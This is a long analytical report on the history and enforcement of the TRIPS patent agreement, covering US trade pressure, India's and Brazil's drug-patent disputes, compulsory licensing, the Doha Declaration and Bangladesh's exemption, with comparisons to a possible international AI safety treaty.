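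Developing countries wanted to make the Paris Convention even looser. They complained that foreign companies took out patents without bringing any technology into the country, and they asked for wider powers to license those patents to local firms. Rich countries blocked the change. According to Legal Anthology's *The TRIPS Negotiations*, patents moved into trade talks because repeated attempts to revise the older treaties at WIPO had failed.

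WIPO also had no good way to punish a country that broke a treaty. Abbott (2025) explains in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* that WIPO's treaties relied on the International Court of Justice, which no country used for this purpose. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the WTO, let a wronged country withdraw trade benefits. Companies that owned patents and copyrights liked this because developing countries that exported farm goods and raw materials could lose those benefits.

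But GATT had dealt almost entirely with trade in goods. In 1978 the United States proposed a GATT code against goods with counterfeit trademarks, but only the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the EU, supported it. Many developing countries thought WIPO should handle the subject.

### The companies behind the proposal

The dollar almost doubled in value between 1978 and 1985, which made American goods expensive abroad. Many American companies and officials also blamed foreign copying for the country's trade problems. In March 1986, 13 American companies formed the Intellectual Property Committee to seek a full agreement on intellectual property in GATT. Its members included the drug makers Pfizer, Merck, Bristol-Myers and Johnson & Johnson, as well as IBM, General Motors and Warner Communications.

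The committee needed allies, because the American government could not win the argument in GATT by itself. In June 1988 it published a joint text with the main business federations of Europe and Japan, setting out the rules they wanted. Catherine Field, an American lawyer who helped negotiate the treaty, writes in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, eds., 2015) that the joint text helped negotiators see which rules business could support.

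Mogens Peter Carl, who led the EC's team, recalls that European drug makers showed little enthusiasm at first because they already had a large home market funded by generous public health insurance. Their support grew as they saw how far the agreement might go. The EC itself agreed to negotiate patent standards only in mid-1988.

Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, later said his company had taken "a leadership role". Correa agrees and doubts that TRIPS would exist without the drug industry's lobbying. Thomas Cottier, who led the Swiss negotiators, thinks the lobbying was critical at the outset but isn't enough to explain the result. Lobbying put patents on the American government's agenda, but Brazil and India still had to agree to TRIPS.

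### Tariffs as pressure

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government impose tariffs on a country whose trade practices it considers unfair, without a ruling from an international body. In 1984 Congress added weak patent protection to the list of unfair practices. It also told the government to consider patent protection when deciding which developing countries could sell some goods in the United States duty-free. A 1988 law then created "Special 301", an annual review that names the countries with the weakest protection.

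The United States opened a Section 301 investigation of South Korea in 1985. South Korea agreed the next year to grant product patents on drugs, before the United States had imposed any tariffs.

Brazil resisted for longer. It had abolished product patents on drugs in 1945 and process patents in 1969, and was among the world's ten largest drug markets, with $2 billion in sales in 1985 (Reagan Library, 1988). The American drug industry complained to its government in June 1987. In July 1988 President Reagan announced sanctions and said officials would choose the goods from a list worth at least $200 million. In October the United States put 100% tariffs on about $40 million of Brazilian drugs, electronics and paper products (Raghavan, 1988).

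Brazil called this an attempt to change its position in the GATT talks. The EC then advised Brazil and other developing countries to ease their objections there, according to SUNS (1988), a newsletter on trade negotiations. In March 1989 the US trade representative, Carla Hills, told Congress that the tariffs would stay until Brazil granted product patents on drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Brazil Trade Sanctions Will Not Be Lifted Unless Drug Patents Are Honored*. The United States lifted them in 1990, after a new Brazilian government promised a patent law. Brazil's congress passed the law in 1996.

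The United States also withdrew some of Thailand's duty-free privileges in 1989, and Thailand began granting product patents on drugs in 1992. India lost duty-free treatment on about $60 million of exports in 1992, mainly drugs and chemicals. The larger threat to India was tariffs on clothing. A. V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator for most of the period from 1989 to 1993, writes that Indian exporters asked why they should suffer for a dispute they had not caused. Such tariffs led exporters in other industries to lobby for settling the patent dispute.

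### From Punta del Este to the Dunkel draft

GATT's members negotiated TRIPS as part of the Uruguay Round, a set of trade talks that also covered farm goods, textiles and services. The main dates, up to the start of product patents on drugs in India, are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1986 | Ministers launch the Uruguay Round at Punta del Este, Uruguay |
| December 1988 | Ministers meeting in Montreal fail to agree on patents, farm trade or textiles |
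| April 1989 | Developing countries accept negotiations on patent standards |
| May 1990 | A group of developing countries, including India, Brazil and China, proposes its own text |
| December 1990 | A meeting in Brussels breaks down over farm trade |
| December 1991 | Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, issues a draft of the whole package |
| April 1994 | Governments sign the package in Marrakesh |
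| January 1995 | TRIPS takes effect |
| December 1997 | The WTO's Appellate Body rules against India over its mailbox |
| March 1999 | India passes a mailbox law |
| January 2005 | India begins granting product patents on drugs |

An AI agreement that followed the same timetable from 2026 would not bind its last major member until 2045.

The 1986 mandate was ambiguous. It mentioned the need for "effective and adequate protection" of intellectual property, but its clearest instruction concerned counterfeit goods. India and Brazil argued that the talks should cover only counterfeits and refused for more than two years to discuss which inventions countries must make patentable. Brazil's ambassador, Rubens Ricupero, said that the rich countries wanted to freeze their technological advantage. At the time, developing countries did only 6% of the world's research and development, according to the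 South Centre.

Ganesan recalls that when the talks began in 1986, India's negotiators spent more energy opposing rules on services than rules on patents. India later became a large exporter of software, and he notes that nobody there now worries much about the services agreement. Governments can misjudge their own interests when they negotiate over a young industry, which would be a risk in AI talks too.

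Correa was at the Montreal meeting when rich countries told developing ones that they would get no concessions on farm goods or textiles without an agreement on intellectual property. Four months later, in April 1989, India and Brazil stopped blocking the talks. In return, negotiators agreed to consider each country's development aims and left open whether GATT or another body would administer the rules.

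Ganesan candidly puts American pressure first among his three reasons for India's change of position. India had also begun to think that it should join the world economy, and it saw other developing countries starting to give way. The Indian press attacked the decision, and one well-known columnist called it a "Black Wednesday for India". India had conceded the main point before studying the subject closely, since the government began serious analysis only in May 1989, as Jayashree Watal, who joined its negotiating team that year, recalled in a South Centre paper (2025).

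Once they had accepted the talks, developing countries tried to limit the damage. In 1990, India, Brazil and their partners proposed a text that would have let each country choose how long patents lasted. Anyone could have obtained an automatic licence to make a patented medicine or food. WIPO, or another suitable body, would have administered the rules instead of GATT.

The chairman, Lars Anell of Sweden, merged the rival proposals into one draft and marked where they disagreed. Piragibe Tarragô, Brazil's chief negotiator on TRIPS, recalls that the chairman noted developing countries' objections but dealt with them only after the rich countries had settled their own differences. In Watal and Taubman's book, Adrian Otten, the GATT official who served as the group's secretary, describes a less clear split between rich and developing countries. Canada often sided with India on drug patents,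 for example, and Europe and the United States disagreed on much of copyright law.

Dunkel's draft settled most of the remaining disputes. Anell himself decided three points that negotiators could not resolve, including how long developing countries could wait before applying the rules. Governments made only two substantive changes to the TRIPS text before signing it. The United States asked for five changes in 1993, including more protection for drugs already in development. It got none of them, though it did win a limit on compulsory licences for semiconductor technology.

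### One package

Governments had to accept the Uruguay Round as a whole, because the new WTO replaced GATT and admitted no country that refused TRIPS. Otten points out that a country that stayed out would also have lost its existing trade rights.

The package also gave developing countries things they wanted. Rich countries agreed to end their special limits on textile imports by 2005, the same year India and others had to introduce drug patents, which Otten says was no coincidence. Rich countries also brought farm trade under the rules, though often with high barriers. WTO members had to take disputes to the WTO before punishing each other, which mattered to countries that had faced Section 301.

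The same system let members enforce patents through trade. If a country lost a case over TRIPS and did not comply, the WTO could let the winner raise tariffs on the loser's goods, so a government that broke a patent rule could hurt its clothing exporters.

### The mailbox

India wanted ten years without drug patents, and no duty to protect new drugs in the meantime. The United States wanted protection for drugs patented since 1986. Switzerland, which had large drug companies of its own, proposed the compromise that became the mailbox:

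1. From January 1995, a country without product patents on drugs had to accept applications and store them with their filing dates.
2. If a stored drug won a patent and approval in another member country, and approval at home, its owner received exclusive marketing rights for up to five years, or until the patent office decided on the application.
3. When the waiting period ended, the country had to examine the stored applications. A successful applicant received a patent for the rest of the 20 years from filing.

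An application from January 1995 that succeeded in January 2005 would thus have ten years left to run. Ganesan writes that a drug took at least seven or eight years to get from a patent to the market. On that assumption, the proposals differed as follows. The last column is an original calculation:

| Proposal | Earliest patents or applications covered | First protected drugs reach the market |
|---|---|---|
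| First American proposal | 1986 | Already on sale by 1995 |
| Swiss compromise, which governments adopted | 1995 | 2002–03 |
| Five-year delay without a mailbox | 2000 | 2007–08 |
| Ten-year delay without a mailbox, as India wanted | 2005 | 2012–13 |

The ten-year delay in TRIPS was therefore worth much less to India than it appeared. Ganesan told his government that five years without a mailbox would be better than ten with one. He estimated that the five-year option would have given Indian firms another 200 new drugs to choose from for copying. Political leaders turned him down because they thought five years was too short to change the law and win over the public.

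This shows that a long transition can cost leading companies little if their new products take years to reach customers anyway. AI products reach customers much faster, so a ten-year delay in AI rules would cost those companies far more.

### The case against India

India soon struggled to keep even the mailbox promise. On 31 December 1994, the government created a mailbox by temporary decree, which lapsed in March 1995. A bill to replace the decree passed the lower house of parliament but stalled in the upper house, then lapsed when parliament dissolved in 1996. The government told patent offices to keep storing applications but did not publish the instruction.

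The United States complained to the WTO in July 1996. India answered that it was meeting its obligation because it had instructed its patent offices to store the applications. But the Patents Act of 1970 still required officials to refuse applications for product patents on drugs. A WTO panel found that an administrative instruction could not reliably override the act, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding in December 1997. A rival firm might later have asked an Indian court to throw out a patent granted on a stored application. India also lost on exclusive marketing rights because it had no law to grant them, though nobody had yet asked for any.

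This was the first WTO ruling on TRIPS. India passed a mailbox law in March 1999, within the 15 months the two countries had agreed on, and backdated it to 1995. In late 2004 the government introduced product patents on drugs by decree, and in March 2005 parliament confirmed them in a law that also limited patents on minor changes to known drugs.

The WTO could judge India's mailbox from the country's published laws, without inspecting a factory or laboratory. It would be about as easy to check whether a country had passed a licensing law required by an AI treaty, but much harder to judge whether officials then refused licences to unsafe developers.

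### Coercion, exchange or conversion

Scholars and negotiators disagree about why developing countries signed. Some stress coercion by the United States, and others stress an exchange of patents for trade. A third explanation is conversion, in which governments came to believe that patents served their own countries. As an original simplification, a government signs if

*M* + *K* > *L*

Here *M* is the value of the new trade benefits, *K* is the existing trade that the country would lose by refusing, and *L* is the cost of the new patent rules. Conversion lowers *L*. If *M* alone is greater than *L*, the country profits from the exchange. If it signs only because of *K*, it has given in to pressure.

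Suppose that *M* = 30, *K* = 40 and *L* = 50. The country signs but ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had raised the subject. If a new government thinks patents will attract foreign investment and therefore estimates *L* at 25, it expects to gain 5 and would sign without any threat.

The American political scientist Susan Sell emphasises the power of companies. In a passage that South Centre quotes, she says that global firms, working through the American government with European and Japanese support, "largely captured" the negotiations. Her book *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) also describes the government's role. The companies had expertise that officials lacked, and the government was already worried about its trade deficit when they approached it. Sell's account best explains how patents entered the talks, and the 1988 joint business text supports it. Her account explains less about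 the final terms, since companies did not get the protection they wanted for older drugs.

In *Information Feudalism* (2002), the Australian legal scholar Peter Drahos and his co-author John Braithwaite argue that TRIPS met none of their three conditions for a democratic bargain: all the affected interests have a voice, everyone understands the likely consequences, and nobody coerces anyone else.

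The negotiators' accounts support much of this. Ganesan and Tarragô both describe American threats, and Correa recalls junior diplomats facing the heads of the American and Japanese patent and copyright offices. India's late start on analysis is further evidence that it did not fully understand the consequences. The claim that developing countries had no voice is weaker. Otten says that any interested country could join the main drafting group and that the chairman reported back to everyone after smaller meetings, though taking part helped a country less if it feared tariffs.

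Drahos also described a "global intellectual property ratchet". *Three Ways of Looking at a Blackbird* (Soave, 2016) borrows the phrase for the view that rich countries kept raising standards at others' expense. On this view, TRIPS was one step in that process, because the United States could seek stricter rules in later deals with single countries, with TRIPS as the minimum.

Negotiators on both sides support the view that countries accepted drug patents in exchange for trade concessions. Tarragô writes that Brazil treated drug patents as a bargaining chip for farm trade, and Correa heard such an exchange offered in Montreal. Carl calls the idea crude and doubts that negotiators made any direct trade. But he represented a bloc that was asking for patents, while Tarragô had to explain to Brazilians what they would get in return.

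The American tariffs on Brazil covered about $40 million of its exports. According to Tarragô, a Brazilian association of chemical and drug makers estimated that a new patent law would add more than $500 million to the country's import bill. The two figures measure different things, since Brazil would get drugs for the money it spent on imports, and the association had an interest in a high estimate. Even so, the tariffs already in force were probably too small to explain why Brazil signed. The fear of further tariffs, and later of losing its GATT rights, must have mattered more.

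Conversion to market-friendly policies cannot explain India's first concession, because India accepted talks on patent standards in April 1989 and its government did not begin economic reforms until 1991. Conversion did make the Dunkel draft easier to accept. Brazil stopped resisting drug patents after a new government took office in early 1990 and adopted market-friendly policies. Cottier and Otten add that the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe made many governments more eager to attract foreign investors.

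India's views changed more on foreign trade and investment than on drug patents. It asked for the longest delay it could get, and its parliament let the mailbox bill lapse. The record suggests that American pressure opened the talks, the single package made refusing too damaging, and policy changes at home then made it easier to agree. The evidence comes largely from participants writing 20 years or more afterwards, who may understate how much they gave in.

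To spread an AI rule this way, a country would need a large *K*. In 1988 Brazil could do little to retaliate against the United States, and China, which backed the developing countries' text in 1990, was still trying to join GATT. China is now the closest follower in AI and can answer American tariffs with its own.

### What remains of the system

The WTO can no longer enforce TRIPS as it did against India. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, so it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. Abbott thinks the WTO failed partly because powerful countries would not let a few trade judges tell them how to behave.

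Abbott nevertheless expects the TRIPS standards to survive. Countries have written them into national laws, which are hard to change because so many groups have a stake in them. WTO members were still notifying the organisation of their intellectual property laws in 2024, and most trade agreements outside the WTO build on the same standards. He compares TRIPS to the "common law" of merchants, shared expectations that people follow without a court to compel them.

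The threat of retaliation also discourages countries from cancelling each other's patents. Abbott imagines the United States cancelling Chinese companies' patents on national security grounds. China could do the same to American companies, which he thinks would probably lose more. An AI safety rule might lack this protection, since a country that relaxed its own rule would not always give others a way to hurt its companies in return.

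Abbott's essay is a forecast, and its evidence concerns the written rules more than their enforcement. He also sees little chance that countries will agree on new rules for subjects that the TRIPS negotiators did not foresee, such as training AI models on copyrighted works. The existing standards may last partly because countries cannot agree on how to change them.

The United States now relies on deals with single countries. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia requires Malaysia to protect intellectual property strongly, and defines intellectual property as TRIPS does. If either country thinks the other has broken the agreement, it can act under its own law after seeking consultations where practicable. Either can also leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement creates no panel of judges, so Malaysia has little protection if the American government decides Malaysia has failed to comply.

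The United States is again using Section 301 against Brazil. In June 2026 the US trade representative's office (USTR, 2026) found Brazil's practices unreasonable on six grounds, including its protection of intellectual property. It proposed tariffs of 25% and scheduled a hearing for July, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). Correa says some developing countries agreed to negotiate TRIPS because they expected a multilateral system to end such unilateral sanctions. Brazil has kept the drug patents it adopted under TRIPS, but it has lost much of the protection against American tariffs it hoped to get in return.

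## How far countries kept the patent rules they signed

Not all countries that signed TRIPS applied it as the drug companies that pushed for it had hoped. The treaty requires patents on inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use, but it defines none of these terms. It also lets governments override patents and gives the poorest countries extra time to comply. Governments and companies have fought over these provisions for more than two decades.

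### India's test for new forms of old drugs

After patenting a molecule, drug companies often patent a salt of it, a crystal form or a slow-release pill. These secondary patents can keep copies off the market after the first patent expires. Critics call this "evergreening". Companies reply that a new form can be safer or easier to take, and that developing it costs money.

When India introduced product patents on drugs in 2005, its parliament added Section 3(d) to the Patents Act. This section denies a patent to a new form of a known substance unless the new form improves its "known efficacy". Salts, crystal forms and similar variants count as the same substance unless they differ significantly in efficacy.

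The Swiss company Novartis tested this rule with Gleevec, a leukaemia drug based on the molecule imatinib. Novartis had sought patents on imatinib in many countries in 1993, when India granted no product patents on drugs. In 1998 it applied for an Indian patent on the "beta crystalline" form of imatinib mesylate, the salt in the pill, and the application went into India's mailbox. In 2003 India gave Novartis exclusive marketing rights, which it used to get court orders against some Indian firms that made copies. Novartis charged $2,666 a month per patient, while Indian firms charged $177 to $266. Novartis also had a programme for people who could not pay.

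The patent office rejected the application in 2006. Novartis also challenged Section 3(d) itself, but the High Court in Madras upheld it in 2007 and the company did not appeal that ruling, according to IP-Watch's *The Judgment in Novartis v India* (2013). The dispute over the patent went on to the country's highest court. The generic maker Natco and a charity, the Cancer Patients Aid Association, were also parties to the Supreme Court of India's *Novartis AG versus Union of India & Others* (2013). The court ruled against Novartis for these reasons:

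1. Imatinib mesylate was a known substance, because Novartis's earlier patent covered imatinib and its salts and scientists had described the mesylate in journals.
2. The beta crystalline form was a new form of that substance, so Section 3(d) applied.
3. For a medicine, "efficacy" means therapeutic efficacy, or how well the drug treats the disease. The new form flowed better in the factory, was more stable and absorbed less moisture, but none of this made it a better treatment.
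4. Novartis had tests on rats in which the body absorbed the new form better than plain imatinib. Better absorption could count if a company proved that it improved treatment, but Novartis had not proved this.

The ruling mattered more for later drugs than for Gleevec. Even if Novartis had won, Indian firms already selling copies could have continued by paying a royalty, and the patent would have expired in 2018.

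American officials and companies complained about Section 3(d), but no government brought a WTO case against it. The legal scholar Thambisetty (2014) discusses the argument that the section does not depart radically from the ways rich countries limit secondary patents. She also cites evidence that it played a surprisingly small role in the rejection of Indian patent applications.

Indian officials did not always apply their strict patent law fully. Ali, Rajagopal and colleagues (2018) classed 72% of the 2,293 drug patents that India granted between 2009 and 2016, about 1,650, as secondary, and judged that the patent office had probably granted some of these against its own law. Other researchers might count fewer, because deciding whether a patent covers only a minor change takes judgement and the study's publisher, AccessIBSA, campaigns for cheaper medicines. Over the same years the office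 rejected 1,723 drug applications, according to an opinion article in The Hindu by researchers who studied the rejections. If both counts are complete, India rejected about 43% of the drug applications it decided, leaving out those that companies abandoned.

India wrote a law that went against the drug companies' wishes, but its patent office then departed from that law in the companies' favour. An AI treaty that required "adequate" safety testing would leave countries similar room when they write their laws and when they apply them.

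### Overriding a patent

Compulsory licences also caused conflict. Between late 2006 and early 2008, Thailand authorised copies of two HIV drugs, a heart drug and several cancer drugs for its public health system. The American company Abbott, which made one of the HIV drugs, withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand in response, including a version of that drug that kept better in hot weather. The US government moved Thailand to a more serious category in its Special 301 review of foreign patent protection. Thailand issued its licences for cancer drugs anyway. Abbott cut the price of its HIV drug in Thailand and dozens of other countries from about $2,200 a year to $1,000.

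For years, Brazil got lower prices by threatening to issue licences. In 2001 Merck cut its prices for two HIV drugs by about 60%, and Roche cut the price of another by about 40%. In 2007, negotiations over one of the Merck drugs, efavirenz, broke down. Merck had offered to cut its price from $1.59 a pill to $1.10, but an Indian copy cost about $0.45. Brazil issued a licence, with a royalty of 1.5%, and imported copies until its own laboratories could make the drug.

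Brazil's choice can be set out as an original simplification. A government saves money by overriding a patent if

*N* × (*p* − *c* × (1 + *r*)) > *T*

Here *N* is the number of pills the government buys each year, *p* is the patent owner's best offer, *c* is the price of a copy, *r* is the royalty rate and *T* is the yearly cost of any retaliation it expects.

About 75,000 Brazilians took efavirenz, or about 27 million pills a year. The licence saved about $17.6 million a year compared with Merck's final offer, so it was worthwhile if Brazil expected retaliation to cost less than that. If Brazil had expected retaliation to cost $10 million a year, Merck could have avoided the licence by offering about $0.82 a pill. If Brazil had expected no retaliation, Merck would have had to offer about $0.46. A credible threat to issue a licence can therefore lower the price without one being issued, but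 the price falls less if the country fears retaliation.

Rich countries have also threatened to override drug patents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer then agreed to sell the pills to the government for $0.95 each instead of about $1.77.

These cases do not show exactly how much of each price cut came from the threat. Competition from Indian copies was already lowering HIV drug prices in many countries. Brazil was also a large buyer with its own drug laboratories, so its threats were more believable than a small country's would have been.

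India issued its first compulsory licence in 2012, to Natco, for Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees a month and supplied only a small fraction of the patients who needed the drug. Natco agreed to charge about 8,800 rupees a month, 97% less, and to pay Bayer a royalty of 6%, later raised to 7%. Bayer challenged the licence in court and lost.

The United States then put pressure on India over both this licence and the Novartis ruling. The US government criticised India in its 2013 Special 301 report, and members of the House of Representatives wrote to President Obama about India that June. India then refused the next two serious licence applications, for a leukaemia drug and a diabetes drug. In 2016 an American business group told the US government that India had privately promised not to issue licences for commercial purposes. India denied making such a promise.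 The applications may have failed on their merits, so the refusals are only weak evidence that the pressure worked.

### The Doha Declaration

Governments had clashed over these powers before most of the licences were issued. In 1998, 39 drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, but they dropped the case in April 2001 because of public anger. Developing countries wanted the WTO to confirm that they could override patents without punishment, and the anthrax scare in autumn 2001 made it harder for the United States to object.

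In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, adopted a declaration on TRIPS and public health. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not" prevent governments from protecting public health, and that each country could choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counted as a national emergency. The declaration mostly confirmed powers the treaty already contained, but it made their use easier to defend. The United States still criticised Thailand afterwards.

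Doha left open how countries without drug factories could use compulsory licences. The ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002, and WTO members agreed on the export system in August 2003. It requires these steps:

1. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the poorest countries, it must also show that it cannot make the drug itself.
2. If the drug has a patent in the importing country, that country issues its own compulsory licence.
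3. The exporting country issues a licence for only that quantity, and the manufacturer must send all of it to the importing country.
4. The manufacturer marks the pills or packets so that customs officers can recognise them, and publishes the quantities and markings on a website.
5. The exporting country reports the licence to the WTO and makes sure that the patent owner receives a payment.

Most of these conditions are meant to prevent leakage. Companies feared that cheap copies made for Africa would end up in Europe or North America, where the companies earned most of their profits.

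### One licence for Rwanda

Canada passed a law in 2004 to let its companies export under this system. Médecins Sans Frontières was looking for a manufacturer, and the Canadian generic maker Apotex developed a pill that combined three HIV drugs. Several companies held the Canadian patents on the ingredients. The law allowed exports only of listed drugs, so the government had to add the combination to the list. Canadian regulators approved the pill in 2006, but no customer had yet notified the WTO.

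Rwanda did so in July 2007, asking for 260,000 packs. Apotex could not agree on terms with the patent owners, so it applied for a compulsory licence, which Canada granted within weeks. Apotex then had to win Rwanda's tender. The first tablets arrived in September 2008, more than four years after Canada passed its law, and the rest arrived a year later.

The order was for 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day. Apotex charged about $0.195 a tablet, or $142 per patient per year, and said it made no profit at that price. The company said it would not use the system again unless Canada simplified it. No other country has imported medicines under the system, although WTO members later made it a permanent part of TRIPS.

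One explanation is that the system was too cumbersome. A generic maker had to develop a product, get it approved and negotiate with patent owners, all to fill one order of limited size under a Canadian licence that lasted only two years. Few companies would do this for a price close to cost.

The other explanation is that countries rarely needed this kind of licence. Indian firms already sold similar three-in-one pills, and India granted no patents on drugs that old, so Rwanda could have bought Indian copies without any of these steps. The licence itself also came quickly once Apotex applied.

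Bolivia's experience supports the first explanation. In 2021 it told the WTO that it wanted 15 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the Canadian company Biolyse offered to make them. Canada never added the vaccine to its list, so Biolyse could not get a licence. Even with a licence, the company would have needed manufacturing knowledge that the patent owner did not have to share.

### The vaccine decision

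In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed a much broader exception, asking WTO members to suspend patents, trade secrets and other rights on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments during the pandemic. In June 2022, after 20 months of talks, members agreed to a narrower exception. For five years, developing countries could authorise vaccine production without the patent owner's consent and export any share of it.

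By then many manufacturers had more vaccine than they could sell. No government had reported using the decision by early 2024, when members gave up on extending it to tests and treatments.

### The poorest countries' exemption

Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed have a much simpler exception. The Doha ministers first let them go without drug patents until 2016. The deadline is now 2033, or the date a country leaves the category if that comes sooner.

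Bangladesh has made full use of this exemption. Its companies meet nearly 97% of domestic demand for medicines and export to about 100 countries, according to *US trade agreement*, an opinion article by Mirza, a Bangladeshi researcher. They were among the first to sell copies of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir and the COVID-19 drug remdesivir. Medicine exports rose from $44.2 million in 2010–11 to $238.5 million in 2025–26, according to Harmachi (2026), *Bangladesh medicine exports ride 'silent revolution' to 40% jump*.

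The exemption can explain only part of this. Bangladesh's national drug policy dates from 1982, well before TRIPS, and favoured local manufacturers. Most of the country's medicines are copies of old drugs with no patents left. Mirza says about 90% of its generics rely on imported raw materials, most of them unpatented.

Bangladesh's industry is also small beside India's, which exports about $30 billion of drugs a year. Italy's copying business appears to have moved to India, but India's did not move to Bangladesh after 2005. Indian firms kept most of their business, and Bangladesh could not easily replace India's chemists and ingredient factories. "Our main problem is raw materials," the head of the industry's association told Harmachi. When a new drug is patented in both India and China, a Bangladeshi firm may legally copy it but struggle to find a legal supplier of the ingredient. A country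 with lax AI rules could face a similar problem if it had to import its chips.

### Bangladesh keeps its exemption

Bangladesh was due to leave the least-developed category on 24 November 2026, and would then have lost the exemption about six years early. The United Nations had already postponed the date from 2024 because of the pandemic, and in February 2026 a newly elected government asked for another three years. The UN General Assembly agreed without opposition on 29 October and moved the date to 24 November 2029, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that the resolution cited economic uncertainty, external shocks and continuing vulnerabilities.

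A UN committee found that Bangladesh exceeds all three thresholds for leaving the least developed country category by a wide margin, according to *WTO sees extended LDC transition period as opportunity for Bangladesh* (2026), from the state news agency BSS. The committee still supported delaying its exit, but urged the government to use the time for reform. Drug makers had something to lose from leaving the category, and clothing exporters also wanted to keep their duty-free access to Europe.

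A trade deal is now part of the threat to the exemption. On 9 February 2026, three days before the election, Bangladesh's interim government signed the *Bangladesh–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Article 2.6 requires Bangladesh to provide "a robust standard of protection for intellectual property" and to enforce it at the border and in the criminal courts. A footnote defines intellectual property using the categories in TRIPS, which include patents. If the United States decides that Bangladesh has broken the agreement and talks fail, it may restore the higher tariffs it announced in April 2025.

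Mirza argues that the agreement removes the exemption and could raise the price of some medicines by as much as 1,000%. The first claim goes further than Article 2.6, which does not mention drug patents or say that the exemption ends. But the article does not preserve the exemption either, and the American government would judge whether Bangladesh's protection was "robust". The 1,000% estimate is hard to believe as a general forecast. Mirza also cites a study's estimate that patents would raise insulin prices by up to 11%, and the average rise in India was about 3%, though Indian firms had already entered the market for many of the drugs.

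Bangladesh would find it hard to refuse an American demand. It sells the United States close to $8 billion of textiles and clothing a year (Kanth 2026, *US extracts sweeping market access in new pact with Bangladesh*), more than 30 times its medicine exports to the whole world. The United States could use that trade to press Bangladesh to narrow a patent exemption that the WTO still allows.

The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. In September the new parliament had still not examined it, according to IANS's *Erstwhile Yunus govt under fire for rushing into bad trade deal* (2026), which reports an argument made in a Dhaka newspaper.

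### Failure or sound design

Drug companies and campaigners for cheap medicines both see this record as a failure, for opposite reasons. The American drug industry has complained for years that India's law denies protection to real inventions and that compulsory licences let governments take what they should pay for. Médecins Sans Frontières called the export system unworkable in 2006, before Rwanda's order. Campaigners say a poor country could use its legal rights only if it was large enough to withstand American pressure.

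Others would call the exceptions sound design, since they lowered the cost of signing. If exceptions had halved the cost of patent rules in the earlier example from 50 to 25, the country's 30 in new trade benefits would have exceeded that cost, and it would have signed without a threat. The transition periods that negotiators bargained for lowered the cost in this way, as did the power to license.

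Exempting the poorest countries also barely reduced the reward for invention, because they buy a tiny share of the world's patented drugs. Brazil and Thailand did cost drug companies money, but a government that can lower a drug's price in a crisis has less reason to leave the treaty.

The second view is more convincing about why the treaty lasted, since India, Brazil and Thailand all kept granting drug patents throughout these disputes. It is less convincing about the export system, which produced one order in more than 20 years and so gave little help to countries that needed it. The conditions that prevented leakage also made the exception expensive to use.

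Exceptions would be harder to design for an AI safety treaty. Exempting a country with 1% of the drug market costs inventors about 1% of their reward, but exempting one with 1% of the world's AI customers could do far more damage if developers elsewhere could rent computers there to train models the treaty forbids. The risk would depend on how much computing the country could host, so it might be more important for a small country with cheap electricity and many data centres to follow the rules than for a large one without them.

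## What patent enforcement can reach outside its territory

A US patent owner can act against a foreign factory only when the factory's work enters the United States, and the owner's chances of success then depend on the form of that work. Customs officers can hold a crate of pills, but a test result or a trained AI model is much harder to stop because it can arrive as a computer file.

### Stopping goods at the border

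TRIPS requires countries to let rights owners ask customs to hold pirated copies of copyrighted works and goods with fake trademarks, but leaves each country to decide whether to do the same for goods that infringe patents. A customs officer can see a fake brand name on a box but can't tell by looking at a pill whether it infringes a patent.

In the United States, the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, makes that judgement:

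1. A patent owner complains that imported goods infringe its patent. It must also show that it has an industry in the United States based on the patent.
2. The commission hears evidence from both sides and usually decides within about a year and a half.
3. If it finds infringement, it can issue an exclusion order, which customs enforces. A limited order covers the companies named in the complaint, while a general order covers infringing goods from anyone.
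4. The president has 60 days to overturn the order on policy grounds.

The U.S. International Trade Commission has power over the goods themselves, as Hamilton explains in a law-journal article on its jurisdiction. A patent owner can therefore win there without getting a foreign manufacturer into an American court. But the commission can't award money, and the president can overturn its orders for policy reasons. In 2013 the Obama administration overturned an order that would have barred imports of some older iPhones and iPads.

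### Goods made abroad by a patented process

Process patents are harder to enforce at the border because the foreign factory may be using the process legally in its own country. The American company Du Pont held a US patent on a way of spinning aramid, the strong fibre it sold as Kevlar. The Dutch company Akzo spun a rival fibre in the Netherlands, and in 1985 the US International Trade Commission barred that fibre from the American market. The law professor Cotropia (2007) told a US Senate committee that, at the time of the Akzo case, the commission was a patent owner's only recourse when someone used its process abroad.

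The European Communities complained to GATT, and in 1989 a panel found that the United States treated imports worse than American goods, whose makers faced patent claims only in the ordinary courts.

Congress had by then opened the courts to these claims too. Under a 1988 law, anyone who imports, sells or uses in the United States a product "made by a process patented in the United States" infringes the patent, unless later steps "materially" change the product or it becomes a trivial part of something else. If it is likely that the factory used the patented process, and the patent owner has made reasonable efforts to find out, a court can make the importer prove otherwise.

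Two rulings from 1996 show how hard it is to say when a product is still "made by" a patented process. Eli Lilly tried to stop imports of the antibiotic cefaclor from Italy. Its patented process produced an intermediate chemical, which the Italian maker turned into cefaclor in several more steps. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, refused to block the imports because those steps had changed the chemical too much. In the other case, a patented process produced a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria then used to make human growth hormone. The court held that the law covered the hormone, though it is an entirely different substance from the plasmid, because Congress had discussed this situation when it wrote the law.

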